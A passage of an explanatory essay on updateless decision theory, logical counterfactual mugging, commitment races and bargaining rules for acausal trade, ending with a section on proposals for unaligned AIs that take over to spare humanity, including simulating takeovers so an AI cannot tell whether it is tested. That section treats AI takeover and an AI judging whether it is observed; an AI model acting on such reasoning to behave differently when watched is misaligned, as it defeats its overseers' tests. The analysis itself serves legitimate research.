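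Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, describes a case in which the repetition doesn't help. An agent pays Omega $100 after a coin toss, and a week later Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss. The agent's starting beliefs still give each side of the coin a probability of one half, so the calculation is the same every week. An agent that follows it for a year pays $5,200 and receives nothing. Reusing one digit of pi would have the same effect.

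How Omega chose the digit also matters. If it used a quantum device to pick a position at random and then looked up the digit there, in the other branch it picked a different position. That branch contains no contradiction, so the deal is no harder to justify than one about a coin flip. But if Omega searched for an odd digit, the paperclip maximizer may never have had any chance of receiving the 10^20 paperclips.

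A partner with more computing power could exploit an agent's ignorance of a digit by offering the deal only on digits where it already knows it will collect. No one can do that with a fair coin before the toss. Nesov rules out this exploitation by stipulating that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. Outside a thought experiment, an agent would need evidence of that independence before paying.

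### What the predictor would be predicting

With an ordinary coin, Omega can find out what an agent would do after tails by running the agent's program and telling it that the coin landed tails. If the deal depends on a digit of pi instead, the program may calculate the digit and discover that Omega is lying. A commenter on Slepnev's post concluded that the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, there is no answer to what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, because the check would have shown that it was odd.

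Logic alone doesn't give an answer either, because anything follows from a false assumption. If the digit is odd, one can prove both that the agent would pay if the digit were even and that the agent would refuse if the digit were even. The programs that trade by proof avoid this problem in the coin trade because each is told that its agent has won. They would also avoid it here if they accepted what Omega told them about the digit.

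Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) proposes a way for Omega to work out what an agent would do if a mathematical fact were different. The 10,001st digit of pi is 5. Suppose an agent's program calculates this digit and pays only if it is odd. To find out what the agent would do if the digit were even, Omega performs "surgery" on the program, replacing the part that works out whether the digit is odd with the answer "no". The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent doesn't get the $10,000. The surgery creates no contradiction, because the altered program is a valid program that differs from the original.

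In the comments, Dai asked how Omega could do this for a world where 0 is odd or 1 is even. Nesov thought this would take the same kind of surgery but be much harder, because so much of the agent's thinking depends on such facts. Dai came to think there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the digit were different, because the answer Omega gets depends on how its program does the surgery. An agent that knew the details would rewrite itself to produce whatever answer earned the reward. Dai concluded that no way of deciding is reflectively consistent if the requirement covers problems like this.

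*stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a later LessWrong discussion, quotes a 2023 draft report by Martín Soto that describes the same obstacle. To simulate an agent that calculates the digit in its head, Omega would have to falsify some of the agent's calculations, and there is no principled way to identify which part of a computation works out the digit's parity. If Omega misses a part, the agent may notice the mismatch and conclude that it is in a simulation.

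As with an ordinary coin, that possibility gives the agent a reason to pay. Dai suggested in 2009 that an agent whose calculator reports "odd" can't tell whether the digit is odd or Omega planted the result. It should then act as if it doesn't know, even if it believes that mathematical truths could not have been otherwise. In the trade between maximizers, suppose the staple maximizer predicts by such surgery and simulation. With payoffs of 10 and 20, the paperclip maximizer should hand over the universe if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its result was planted. With the original payoffs, a chance of one in ten billion is enough. A participant in the later discussion similarly proposed that an agent could always allow for being wrong about the fact. But this reason weakens as the agent becomes surer of its own calculation.

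Slepnev preferred a rule based on the length of proofs. To decide what an agent would do if the digit were even, Omega should look for the shortest proof that starts from that assumption. A proof that works directly from the agent's program may take a few lines. One could also calculate a million digits, reach a contradiction and deduce anything from it, but that proof will be very long, so the rule ignores it.

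Dai's discussion with Slepnev revealed a weakness in the rule. A digit's parity might have an unexpectedly short proof, and the agent would then lose out through no fault of its own. The reply was that a fact may serve as a logical coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. This would at least keep the rule from extending to 1 + 1 = 2, because an agent able to think about such deals would already have known that fact and would never have committed to a deal that depended on it. The boundary is still not sharp, because a digit that one agent cannot compute may be trivial for another.

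### Building ignorance into an agent

In September 2013 Slepnev took the problem to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI. His *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* credits most of the ideas to himself and Paul Christiano. They wanted an agent that would pay in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi but would still calculate the digit if someone offered it an ordinary bet. The agent would follow a *logical prior*, a set of weights on mathematical possibilities that it inherits from makers who couldn't yet tell which possibilities were contradictory.

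Standard probability theory can't provide these weights. If the axioms of arithmetic are certain, everything that follows from them is certain too, so the probability that the digit is odd must be 0 or 1. The participants therefore needed a way to give weight to theories that are inconsistent but don't appear to be.

They first tried to build theories at random, adding one axiom at a time and checking only that no short proof led to a contradiction. This could get stuck when a statement and its denial each led to a short contradiction. Next they gave each theory a quality score equal to its chance of passing a randomly chosen consistency test. They said that A implied B if adding B to A didn't lower the score. But on this definition, arithmetic would imply both that arithmetic is consistent and that it isn't.

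Their third attempt seemed to work. It starts with several theories, such as ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". The agent samples valid proofs from these theories at random, with a probability that depends on their length. To judge an option, it looks at the sampled proofs that derive a payoff from taking that option. If three quarters of them by weight derive a payoff of $100, the agent assigns that payoff a probability of three quarters. This works even when a theory is inconsistent, because the agent never has to accept everything the theory implies.

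An agent that chose its answers directly in this way would still guess when offered a straight bet on the digit. An earlier idea of Dai's solved this by having the agent choose which program to run next instead of which answer to give. Suppose a straight bet wins $100 for a correct guess and loses $100 for a wrong one. An agent that doesn't know the digit would value three programs as follows.

| Program | Counterfactual mugging | Straight bet |
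|---|---|---|
| never calculates the digit, and pays when asked | $4,950 | $0 |
| always calculates the digit and does what is best given the result | $0 | $100 |
| pays when asked, but calculates the digit before betting | $4,950 | $100 |

The agent picks the third program. It is willing to calculate, and it ignores the result only where using it would have meant losing Omega's reward.

The notes don't specify where the logical prior should come from. The method works "given a suitable prior", so someone has to decide which theories to include and how much weight to give each. If the list included a theory in which 1 + 1 = 3, the agent might honour deals that depended on it. Slepnev had earlier proposed using whatever the agent's programmers were unsure about when they wrote it. He thought logical priors were very likely the right answer for someone deciding what kind of AI to write, but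 he saw that Dai was asking the harder question of how an agent that already exists should decide. Dai's paperclip maximizer wakes up with a working calculator, and the story doesn't specify whose uncertainty it should use.

### The price of staying ignorant

Soto argued in 2024 that agents face a fundamental trade-off between using what they learn and keeping the advantages of not using it. An agent that might face counterfactual mugging over the trillionth digit of pi has a reason not to act on that digit. It also has many reasons to learn the digit, since mathematical knowledge is useful in ways nobody can list in advance.

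An agent can avoid the trade-off if it can foresee the situations. In one of Soto's examples, a quiz show host asks whether the digit is odd or even. Suppose the prize is $1,000, and the agent will face either the quiz or Omega. Using the digit in the quiz raises the expected prize from $500 to $1,000, and ignoring it with Omega is worth $4,950. An agent that must treat the digit the same way in both situations should ignore it if the chance of meeting Omega is above about 9 percent. But an agent that foresees both can plan to use the digit in the quiz and ignore it with Omega, which is how the third program in the table works.

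Usually an agent can't make such a complete plan. Soto argues that it can't get around this by learning everything first and then deciding which knowledge to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, the knowledge has already influenced its conduct, and the advantage of ignorance is gone. Otherwise, the agent is still following its earlier beliefs. Soto and Demski had found that their framework for agents that learn mathematics as they go left open what such an agent should update on.

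Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents should have no reason to fear information unless another agent is specifically punishing them for what they know. They respond to news as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that his talk of agents "scared" to learn was a caricature. He worries that an agent can decide badly when it settles in advance which of its acts may depend on what it learns. In bargaining, this can lead agents to commit before they have thought about what the others will do.

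Yudkowsky's reply is enough for the quiz and the mugging, where a good policy specifies when to use the digit. It helps less when the agent discovers a fact's importance only by doing the mathematics. An updateless agent can leave decisions about such facts to its later self, but it has to judge from its early beliefs whether that is safe.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

One commenter on Soto's argument proposed, as a compromise, that an agent should update on what it calculates but not on what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It still cooperates when someone predicts how it would respond to an observation, and the commenter expects problems of this kind to be common in the real world. These are the choices of three kinds of agent that have won control of the universe, assuming that the partner would reliably do the same.

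| What the agent updates on | An ordinary coin it has seen land | A digit of pi it has calculated |
|---|---|---|
| observations and computations | keeps the universe | keeps the universe |
| computations only | hands it over | keeps the universe |
| neither | hands it over | hands it over |

The compromise gives up the gains in Dai's problem. The commenter accepts this loss because such cases seem rare, and adds that an agent expecting one could commit itself beforehand, perhaps by building another agent to act for it. Dai's original complaint then applies again, because such an agent isn't reflectively consistent. Soto worried that it would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much about anything, and might choose badly. He also doubted that other agents would all give up the advantages of ignoring what they calculate.

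Soto also objected that there may be no sharp line between what an agent calculates and what it observes. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who attacked the distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone and truths that depend on how the world is. The commenter thought the line was clear enough for an agent with a defined channel for its observations. Even then, the line can fall in awkward places. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a safe that holds some ordinary fact and opens only for someone who solves a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe feels like not knowing the solution. In Dai's problem, a paperclip maximizer that looked up the digit in a printed table would have observed it, so the compromise would require it to hand over the universe, which it would keep if it had worked out the same digit itself.

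## Which starting beliefs set the terms, and how the gains are divided

An agent that honours the deals it would have made must know what the terms would have been. In the coin trade, the terms are easy to work out because both maximizers initially give heads a probability of one half and the only possible deal is a full swap. If their starting odds differ, or if the winner can hand over part of its universe, they could have agreed to many different deals, or to none.

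### Different odds, different terms

Take the modest payoffs, 10 of the winner's own good or 20 of the other's. Suppose the paperclip maximizer hands over a share x of its universe after heads, and the staple maximizer hands over a share y of its own after tails. If the paperclip maximizer starts out giving heads a probability of h, the deal costs it an expected 10hx paperclips and brings it 20(1 − h)y. It therefore gains when

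y/x > h / (2(1 − h)).

If the staple maximizer starts out giving heads a probability of k, it gains when

y/x < 2k / (1 − k).

| Paperclip maximizer's starting probability of heads | Staple maximizer's starting probability of heads | Values of y/x that benefit both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 to 6 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 to 6 |

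A full swap has a y/x of 1, so it benefits both agents only in the first and last rows. In the second row, both agents expect the paperclip maximizer to win, so it wants more in return for what it will probably have to give. In the third, the staple maximizer has to give its whole universe for between half and two thirds of the paperclip maximizer's. No deal works in the fourth row because each agent is too confident of winning.

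In general, both can gain only if the paperclip maximizer's odds on heads are less than four times the staple maximizer's. With the original payoffs, the limit is 10^20 times, so a difference in beliefs would rarely prevent a deal, but the range of acceptable terms is enormous.

Agreeing on the odds doesn't settle the terms either. In the first row, a winner that sees heads could hand over everything, or it could hand over 60 percent, since both sides would have accepted that too. The winner can't follow the rule "do what you would have agreed to" until someone specifies the starting beliefs and the split.

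Thought experiments usually stipulate a fair coin, but Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that a real agent has to learn what situation it is in, so its starting beliefs must be broad enough to include many strange possibilities. One of his examples is Lizard World, which works like No-mega because lizards there reward anyone whose policy is updateful. Suppose an agent starts out believing that it is equally likely to end up in Lizard World or on Earth, and the lizards' reward is worth $20,000. Under those beliefs, a policy of paying Omega on Earth is worth $2,475 in expectation, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000. An updateless agent therefore refuses, however much evidence it later gets that it is on Earth.

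A commenter suggested that worlds with opposite rewards might cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. He still expected that, in many situations, an agent with broad beliefs would act more on imaginary possibilities than on what it knew about its own branch, unless someone had designed it not to.

### Committing before thinking

When many divisions would benefit both agents, each prefers one that favours itself. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can go wrong for agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible demand if refusing would leave it worse off, which gives others a reason to make demands. The standard illustration is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses.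 A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has thrown his out too.

The coin trade becomes a game of Chicken if the winner can hand over part of its universe. Suppose the coin is fair and each agent either commits or waits. An agent that commits will hand over only 60 percent of its universe, and only to a partner that would hand over everything. An agent that waits learns what the other has done and chooses its best response. If both wait, they settle on a full swap. Before the toss, each agent can expect these amounts of its own good, with the paperclip maximizer's listed first.

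| | Staple maximizer waits | Staple maximizer commits |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer waits | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| Paperclip maximizer commits | 12, 6 | 5, 5 |

An agent that waits and then learns that its partner has committed accepts 6, because it would expect only 5 without a deal. If it thinks its partner will wait with probability p, it expects 12p + 5(1 − p) from committing and 10p + 6(1 − p) from waiting, so committing is better when p is above one third. Two agents that each think the other will probably wait therefore both commit, and each expects 5, though each would have expected 10 if both had waited. In a large population where neither choice does better, two thirds of agents commit, four ninths of meetings end without a deal, and each agent expects about 7.3.

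Kokotajlo explains that an agent commits first, in this sense, if it commits before learning about the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier in time. Thinking can therefore weaken an agent's position as much as observing can, because an agent that works out what its partner would do may discover a commitment it then has to accommodate. This gives each agent a reason to commit before thinking much, so it may commit foolishly. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

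*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, denies that agents are under this time pressure. According to the paper, an agent has plenty of time to think because it faces only two deadlines. It must decide before it learns the other agents' commitments by simulating them, and before its own deliberation takes too much computation for any other agent to simulate.

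This answer works well if an agent can think about bargaining in general without learning much about its partner. But in acausal trade, an agent often has only general reasoning to rely on. If it concludes that agents like its partner usually demand 12, it has learned about its partner's commitment without simulating anyone.

Threats make things worse because they can leave an agent with less than if it had never heard of the other. Suppose a vault holds 8 paperclips, and after tails the staple maximizer could melt them but would lose 1 staple by doing so. It commits to melting them unless the paperclip maximizer would hand over 30 percent of its universe for nothing after heads. The paperclip maximizer loses an expected 1.5 paperclips if it gives in and 4 if it refuses, so an agent that looks only at consequences gives in. As with blackmail, the threat would have been pointless if the staple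 maximizer had known that the paperclip maximizer had already committed to refuse. But if each commits without knowing of the other's commitment, the staple maximizer melts the paperclips after tails, and both lose.

### What updateless choice can and cannot fix

An updateless agent can see its partner's commitment without having to give in to it. Suppose most partners demand 12 only from agents that would give in, and a fraction c demand it from everyone. A policy of refusing is worth 5c + 10(1 − c) and a policy of giving in is worth 6, so refusing is better when c is below 0.8. In that case, the updateless agent refuses even when it meets a partner that has already committed, although giving in would be worth 1 more at that point. If partners can predict this, most of them have no reason to make the demand.

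But the same agent can use its starting beliefs to justify demands. If it starts out believing there is more than a one-third chance that its partner would give way, it commits to demanding 12, and a partner with similar beliefs does the same. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making very many commitments at once. Becoming updateless protects an agent from being coerced later, but it makes the outcome depend on what both agents believed when they did so. Soto's trade-off between learning and keeping the advantages of ignoring what one learns also applies, because early beliefs are likely to be poor.

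Being updateless doesn't guarantee an agent a larger share than others get, either. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai describes a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones, who meet in random pairs to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which kind they face. The updateless agents cooperate because most of their partners reason as they do, so the causal agents do better by defecting. With Hofstadter's payoffs and 10 percent causal agents, an updateless agent expects $2.70 and a causal agent expects $4.60. Wei Dai lists this result and the commitment race among the open problems of decision theory.

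An agent can discourage greedy demands by refusing them some of the time. If the full swap is fair, a demander should expect no more than 10 from asking for 12. Accepting the demand with a probability just under 5/7 achieves this, because 12 × 5/7 + 5 × 2/7 = 10. The agent then expects about 5.7 for itself, only about 0.3 less than if it always accepted. This deterrent works as intended only if both sides agree on what is fair. A partner that sincerely thought 12 for itself and 6 for the other was fair would treat the full swap as a greedy demand, and on the same principle would accept it only about 20 percent of the time.

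### Revising the starting beliefs

A policy adopted early may be bad because the agent failed to think of some possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin, distinguishes two ways to respond when the agent later thinks of it. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its policy. An *open-minded* one works out what its starting beliefs should have been had it considered the possibility, then follows the policy that those beliefs rank best among those still available.

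This differs from updating on an observation. A paperclip maximizer that always knew the coin could land heads doesn't learn of a new possibility when the coin lands heads, so being open-minded does not excuse it from the deal.

In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her perfectly and acts on the prediction. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy is to dare whatever she sees, because the predictor foresees this and swerves. But some predictors may be "crazy" and dare whatever she would do. If she starts out believing with probability c that her opponent is crazy, always daring is worth −10c and giving way to a predictor that dares is worth −1, so she should give way if c is above one tenth.

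Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare, sees the predictor dare, and only then realises that it may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she still dares. If she is open-minded and decides that she should have assigned this a probability of one half from the start, she values daring at −5 and swerving at −1, so she swerves.

An ordinary predictor can exploit this by daring just to make Alice think of crazy predictors, knowing that she will then give way. The paper also describes another kind of open-minded agent, which goes back to its old plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit it like this. If Alice were this kind of agent, she would dare, even though her revised beliefs imply that daring is much the worse choice. The paper favors the first kind, even though predictors can sometimes exploit it.

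A commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The authors replied that the open-minded agent gives up no expected value, in the sense they consider relevant, because it does what would have been best by the beliefs it now thinks it should have started with. This reply is sound if those beliefs are better. But in a commitment race, the partner responds to how easily the agent changes its plan, and if it can foresee the change, it may wait for it.

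The coin trade shows both the appeal and the danger. Suppose a winner planned to hand over its universe because it assumed its partner was a perfect predictor. After seeing heads, it realises the partner might always keep its own universe, and decides it should have given this a probability of 0.6 from the start. Giving would then raise the probability of receiving anything by only 0.4, but with the modest payoffs, giving is worthwhile only if the increase is more than 0.5. The open-minded winner therefore keeps its universe, perhaps rightly, but a winner that wants to avoid giving now has a motive to look for possibilities it missed.

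Everything therefore depends on what beliefs the agent "should" have had, which the paper leaves to a further theory. New awareness can involve something less stark than a crazy driver. A footnote suggests that a partner may have made its commitment because of some idea of fairness that the agent had never considered. Economists have studied a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which an agent that thinks of a new possibility keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If it thought heads twice as likely as tails before, it still does. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with slightly less than full confidence in its original beliefs may appear to break this rule, because it may drop those beliefs and adopt others that it had held in reserve. This seems reasonable after a discovery that changes its whole outlook.

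An open-minded agent may also have reason to fix its policy, because a fixed policy can be easier for other agents to simulate and so may work better as a commitment. That brings back the original pressure to commit early.

### Bargaining among an agent's own hypotheses

An agent could treat the candidate sets of starting beliefs as parties to a bargain instead of looking for one correct set. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) develops this approach with the example of people who build an AI without being sure what they value. They think they are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and the AI will soon be able to find out which. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Filling it with the one they don't value is worth nothing.

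Updateless choice works well if each hypothesis about human values concerns only the world where it is true. But a hypothesis might also concern the other world, so that people who value puppies would also want puppies made in the world where people value rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor. They don't require the other world to exist, because one world can contain facts that describe another, such as a detailed simulation of it or the mathematics that specifies it, and someone's values can depend on those facts.

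| Policy | Each hypothesis values its good only in its own world | Each hypothesis values its good in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| make what people value in each world | 95 | 95 |
| make the wrong thing in each world | 0 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, the updateless AI always makes rainbows, because they are easier to make. It keeps making them even after it learns for certain that people value puppies.

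Demski's rule starts from a fallback policy, π₀, which is what an updateful agent would do. The gain of a hypothesis i from another policy π is how much better π does than the fallback by that hypothesis:

Gᵢ(π) = EUᵢ(π) − EUᵢ(π₀).

The agent chooses the policy with the largest product of these gains. This is the Nash bargaining solution, applied to hypotheses instead of people.

In the nosy case, the fallback is to make what people value in each world, which gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Always making rainbows would give them 0 and 200, and always making puppies would give them 180 and 0. The AI keeps to the fallback because it is already on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no policy does better for one hypothesis without doing worse for the other.

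The rule does change the policy when both hypotheses can gain. Suppose each world can hold either 10 units of the good that people value there or 20 units of the other good. The fallback gives each nosy hypothesis 10. If the AI makes the other good in each world, each hypothesis gets 20, a gain of 10 over the fallback. The product of the gains is 10 × 10 = 100, so the AI makes the swap. This trade works like the coin trade, except that it is between two hypotheses inside one agent instead of two maximizers.

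A policy on the Pareto frontier is the best, or tied for best, under some set of starting beliefs. Demski calls these beliefs the "fair" prior, as distinct from the "honest" prior, which contains the agent's actual odds. In the puppies case, the fair prior gives the puppy hypothesis a weight of about 0.53 instead of 0.5, which exactly offsets the extra difficulty of making puppies. An agent that follows the rule may therefore give the sides of a fair coin unequal weights.

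A commenter asked what is wrong with making rainbows everywhere if, under both hypotheses, a good's value doesn't depend on which world it is in. Demski replied that the even odds might represent uncertainty about people's true values rather than what people want. In that case, always making rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe if people turn out to value puppies. He argued that his rule is better by people's true values, whatever those are. That is true only in comparison with the updateful fallback, which his rule never does worse than. If people value rainbows in both worlds, always making rainbows would have given them 200, while his rule gives them 100. His rule protects against disaster but lowers expected value, and later in the exchange Demski seemed to accept part of the commenter's point.

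Whether the rule allows trade between branches depends on which hypotheses are the parties to the bargain. If one party is the heads branch, the other is the tails branch, and each cares only about itself, then handing over the universe after heads leaves the heads branch with no paperclips instead of 10. That is below its fallback, so the bargain fails. Demski noticed the same problem with counterfactual mugging in his earlier essay, where he could only imagine that the losing branch might sometimes pay as part of some larger bargain. If each hypothesis instead covers both outcomes of the coin toss, and the partner reliably matches what the agent does, handing over the universe raises the agent's expectation from 5 paperclips to 10, and no party vetoes it.

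The terms also depend on how the agent divides its beliefs into hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses share a gain of 12. The rule maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets 6. If the agent instead describes the second hypothesis as two nearly identical ones that gain together, the rule maximizes the first hypothesis's gain times the square of the second's, and the split becomes 4 and 8. Demski suggests adjusting for each hypothesis's probability, which makes the result less sensitive to how the agent divides its beliefs.

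He also points out a more serious fault. If two hypotheses imply exactly opposite values, any gain under one is a loss under the other. A policy that makes things worse under neither must therefore have gains of zero under both, so the whole product is zero and the policy scores no better than the fallback, however much it improves things under the other hypotheses. If the agent considers so many hypotheses that each has an exact opposite, any policy that improves on the fallback under one does worse under another. Demski suggests requiring only that the policy be good for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes people's real values. But that requires some way to choose the coalition, which is part of what the bargain was meant to avoid.

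A commenter spotted a simpler error in Demski's rule, which is that two losses multiply to a positive number. In the puppies case, a policy of making nothing in either world would score (−90) × (−100) = 9,000, while the fallback scores zero. The Nash solution is usually restricted to outcomes where nobody does worse than the fallback, and Demski's rule needs the same restriction.

### Whether everyone would choose the same split

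If all bargainers used the Nash solution, they could work out the terms of a deal without communicating. One argument that acausal trade leads to this solution treats gains in utility as goods with a price. Under this argument, there must be some price at which both sides' gains from the deal are worth the same and no other deal has a higher total value.

To see why these conditions pick out the Nash solution, let the two gains be a and b. They are worth the same if each unit of b is worth a/b units of a. The total value is then at its highest when no small change in the deal raises it, so for small changes da and db along the frontier,

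da + (a/b) × db = 0, or b × da + a × db = 0.

The left side of the second equation is the change in the product ab, so the product has also stopped rising. If the parties can randomise between deals, as is usually assumed, the product is at its maximum.

For example, suppose both maximizers agree that the coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Without a deal, they expect 6 paperclips and 4 staples. If the staple maximizer hands over everything after tails and the paperclip maximizer hands over a share x after heads, they expect 14 − 6x paperclips and 12x staples. The product of the gains, (8 − 6x)(12x − 4), is largest when x is 5/6. The paperclip maximizer then gains 3 paperclips and the staple maximizer gains 6 staples. Along this part of the frontier, giving up one paperclip yields two staples, so the two gains are worth the same at that exchange rate.

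The first condition is the weak point, because requiring the gains to be equal in value is already a view about fairness. An agent that rejects this view has no reason to accept the conclusion. In an ordinary market, the goods exchanged are worth the same at the going price, but buyers and sellers don't usually benefit equally. Someone who would have paid $100 for a $10 umbrella gains far more than the shop does. Requiring a Pareto optimal deal doesn't settle how to divide the gains, because Treutlein's result about shared weights implies that many different weights lead to such deals.

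The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a well-known alternative, makes each side's gain proportional to the most that side could gain without leaving the other worse off than before. With the 60 percent coin, those maximum gains are 6 paperclips and 9 staples.

| Deal | Share the paperclip maximizer hands over after heads | Expected paperclips | Expected staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 6 | 4 |
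| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 76% | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Nash | 83% | 9 | 10 |
| full swap | 100% | 8 | 12 |

Both rules rest on reasonable principles. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the Nash solution, and under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, improving one side's options never reduces that side's share. Here the paperclip maximizer does better under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the staple maximizer does better under Nash, so each has a motive to consider the rule that favours it more principled. Demski, who uses the Nash solution in his proposal, writes that he chose it "mostly out of habit".

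Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each committed to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet, their commitments lock them into all-out war. In the coin example, the two solutions differ by less than half a paperclip and less than one staple, but if each agent insists on its own solution, they lose more than 3 paperclips and 5 staples.

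Even agents that use the same rule may apply it to different starting beliefs. If the paperclip maximizer gives heads a probability of 0.75 and the staple maximizer gives it 0.5, then under the Nash solution the paperclip maximizer hands over about 58 percent of its universe and the staple maximizer hands over all of its own. If both had started at 0.5, each would have handed over its whole universe.

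The fallback also affects how the gains are divided. In the example with the 60 percent coin, suppose the staple maximizer can again threaten to melt 8 paperclips after tails by giving up 1 staple. If the agents take the fallback to be what happens when it carries out the threat, the paperclip maximizer's fallback drops by 3.2 paperclips and the staple maximizer's by only 0.4 staples. The Nash solution then moves to a full swap, and the paperclip maximizer loses a further paperclip even though nobody melts anything. The agents can remove this reward for making threats by taking the fallback to be what each would do if it ignored the other. But they have to agree to this, and the agent with the better threat would prefer not to.

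Agents that differ from each other therefore have no clear reason to arrive at exactly the same split, but they may not need to if they can tolerate small differences. A paperclip maximizer that considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky terms fair could accept the Nash terms with a probability of just under 86 percent, so that the staple maximizer gains nothing by asking for more. The paperclip maximizer would still expect about 8.6 paperclips, compared with 6 if it always refused. Under this policy, agents lose more the further apart their ideas of fairness are, and two agents with similar ideas can keep most of the gains from trade. An agent can adopt the policy only if it hasn't already committed to a single rule.

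## A proposed trade between branches where AI is aligned and branches where it is not

The most discussed concrete proposal for trade between branches concerns the future of AI. In some branches, people build a superintelligent AI that serves human aims (an *aligned* AI) and settle a large part of the universe with its help. In others, an AI with different aims takes over. Under the proposal, people in the first kind of branch devote some of their resources to the aims of the AIs in the second kind, and in return those AIs let the humans there live.

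An AI that wants paperclips loses almost nothing by leaving one planet alone, while many people would give up a lot of distant planets so that their families could live on this one. As in the coin trade, each side gives up something the other values more.

### Why the AI needs a reason to be generous

In 2022 Nate Soares argued that updateless reasoning alone would not lead a superintelligent AI to leave humanity a few stars. An updateless paperclip maximizer cooperates only when cooperating gets it more paperclips, and humans it has already overpowered have nothing to offer it.

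People who still had the AI locked up would do little better. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that it would share half the universe with them. They release it because that expected quarter of the universe is more than they hope to get from the next AI. They would also release an AI that looked the same to them but would not share. In the earlier inequality, q then equals r, so the AI gains nothing by sharing. Soares thought that people who understood an AI's mind well enough to tell the difference could probably build an aligned one instead.

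A commenter asked about neighbouring quantum branches where humanity succeeds, since people there would have resources to trade. Soares allowed that such a trade might achieve a little, but he doubted that the survivors could work out what each AI wanted or would choose to use their resources this way.

### Paying through simulations

Matolcsi (2024) replied in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that Soares had mostly answered weaker proposals. His own proposal works as follows.

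1. People build an aligned AI and come to control a large part of the universe.
2. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough that an AI just smart enough to take over can't tell them from reality.
3. When an unaligned AI takes over in a simulation, they watch what it does. To pass, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave the humans otherwise unharmed, and rewrite itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes capable enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
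4. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails gets at most a server to run on.
5. An unaligned AI that takes over in the real world doesn't know that its world is real. Sparing the humans costs it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is a simulation, so it should spare them if it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is above one in eleven.

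The AI may then conquer the rest of the universe. It will grow more confident that its world is real, but by then it will have already bound itself. The AI therefore gives its side of the deal before it knows whether its world is real, whereas the people have to give theirs after they know that they have won.

Sparing humanity might require the AI to give up more than one planet. The fastest way to start colonizing space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, so leaving humans alive could delay the AI. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay makes about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently unreachable. The AI would also lose territory to any expanding alien civilizations, and Matolcsi puts the total loss at no more than one part in 100 million per year. He would be surprised if sparing humanity caused more than a year's delay.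 He also concedes that the deal would do little to prevent killing during the takeover, when a small improvement in the AI's chance of winning is worth far more to it than ten planets.

With simulations, the people don't have to guess what an AI in another branch wants, because they reward each simulated AI with whatever it values. The deal can also appeal to an AI that has no interest in acausal trade, even one that follows causal decision theory, as long as it thinks it may be in a simulation.

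For an AI that maximizes the expected number of paperclips across all branches, the number of simulations makes no difference. Suppose the two kinds of branch have equal weight. The people in each aligned branch could run a million simulations and give the AI ten planets for each, or run one simulation and give it ten million planets. Either way, an AI that spares humans gains ten million planets in an aligned branch for every planet it gives up in a takeover branch. Soares therefore said that the simulations added nothing to the trade. Matolcsi agreed about such an AI but thought the first AI to take over might reason less consistently and be swayed by a high chance of being in a simulation.

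Soares also considered an AI that cares only about its own experiences. He argued that running many copies of it and rewarding only those that obey is a threat, which a sensible AI would ignore. Matolcsi answered that even an AI that fails gets a server, so it is better off than if nobody had created it.

### The break-even payment

Let A be the weight of the branches where people control an aligned AI, and T the weight of the branches where an AI has taken over. The AI gives up a share c of its universe if it spares the humans, and the people offer a share y of theirs. Let d be how much more likely the people are to give this share if the AI spares the humans than if it doesn't.

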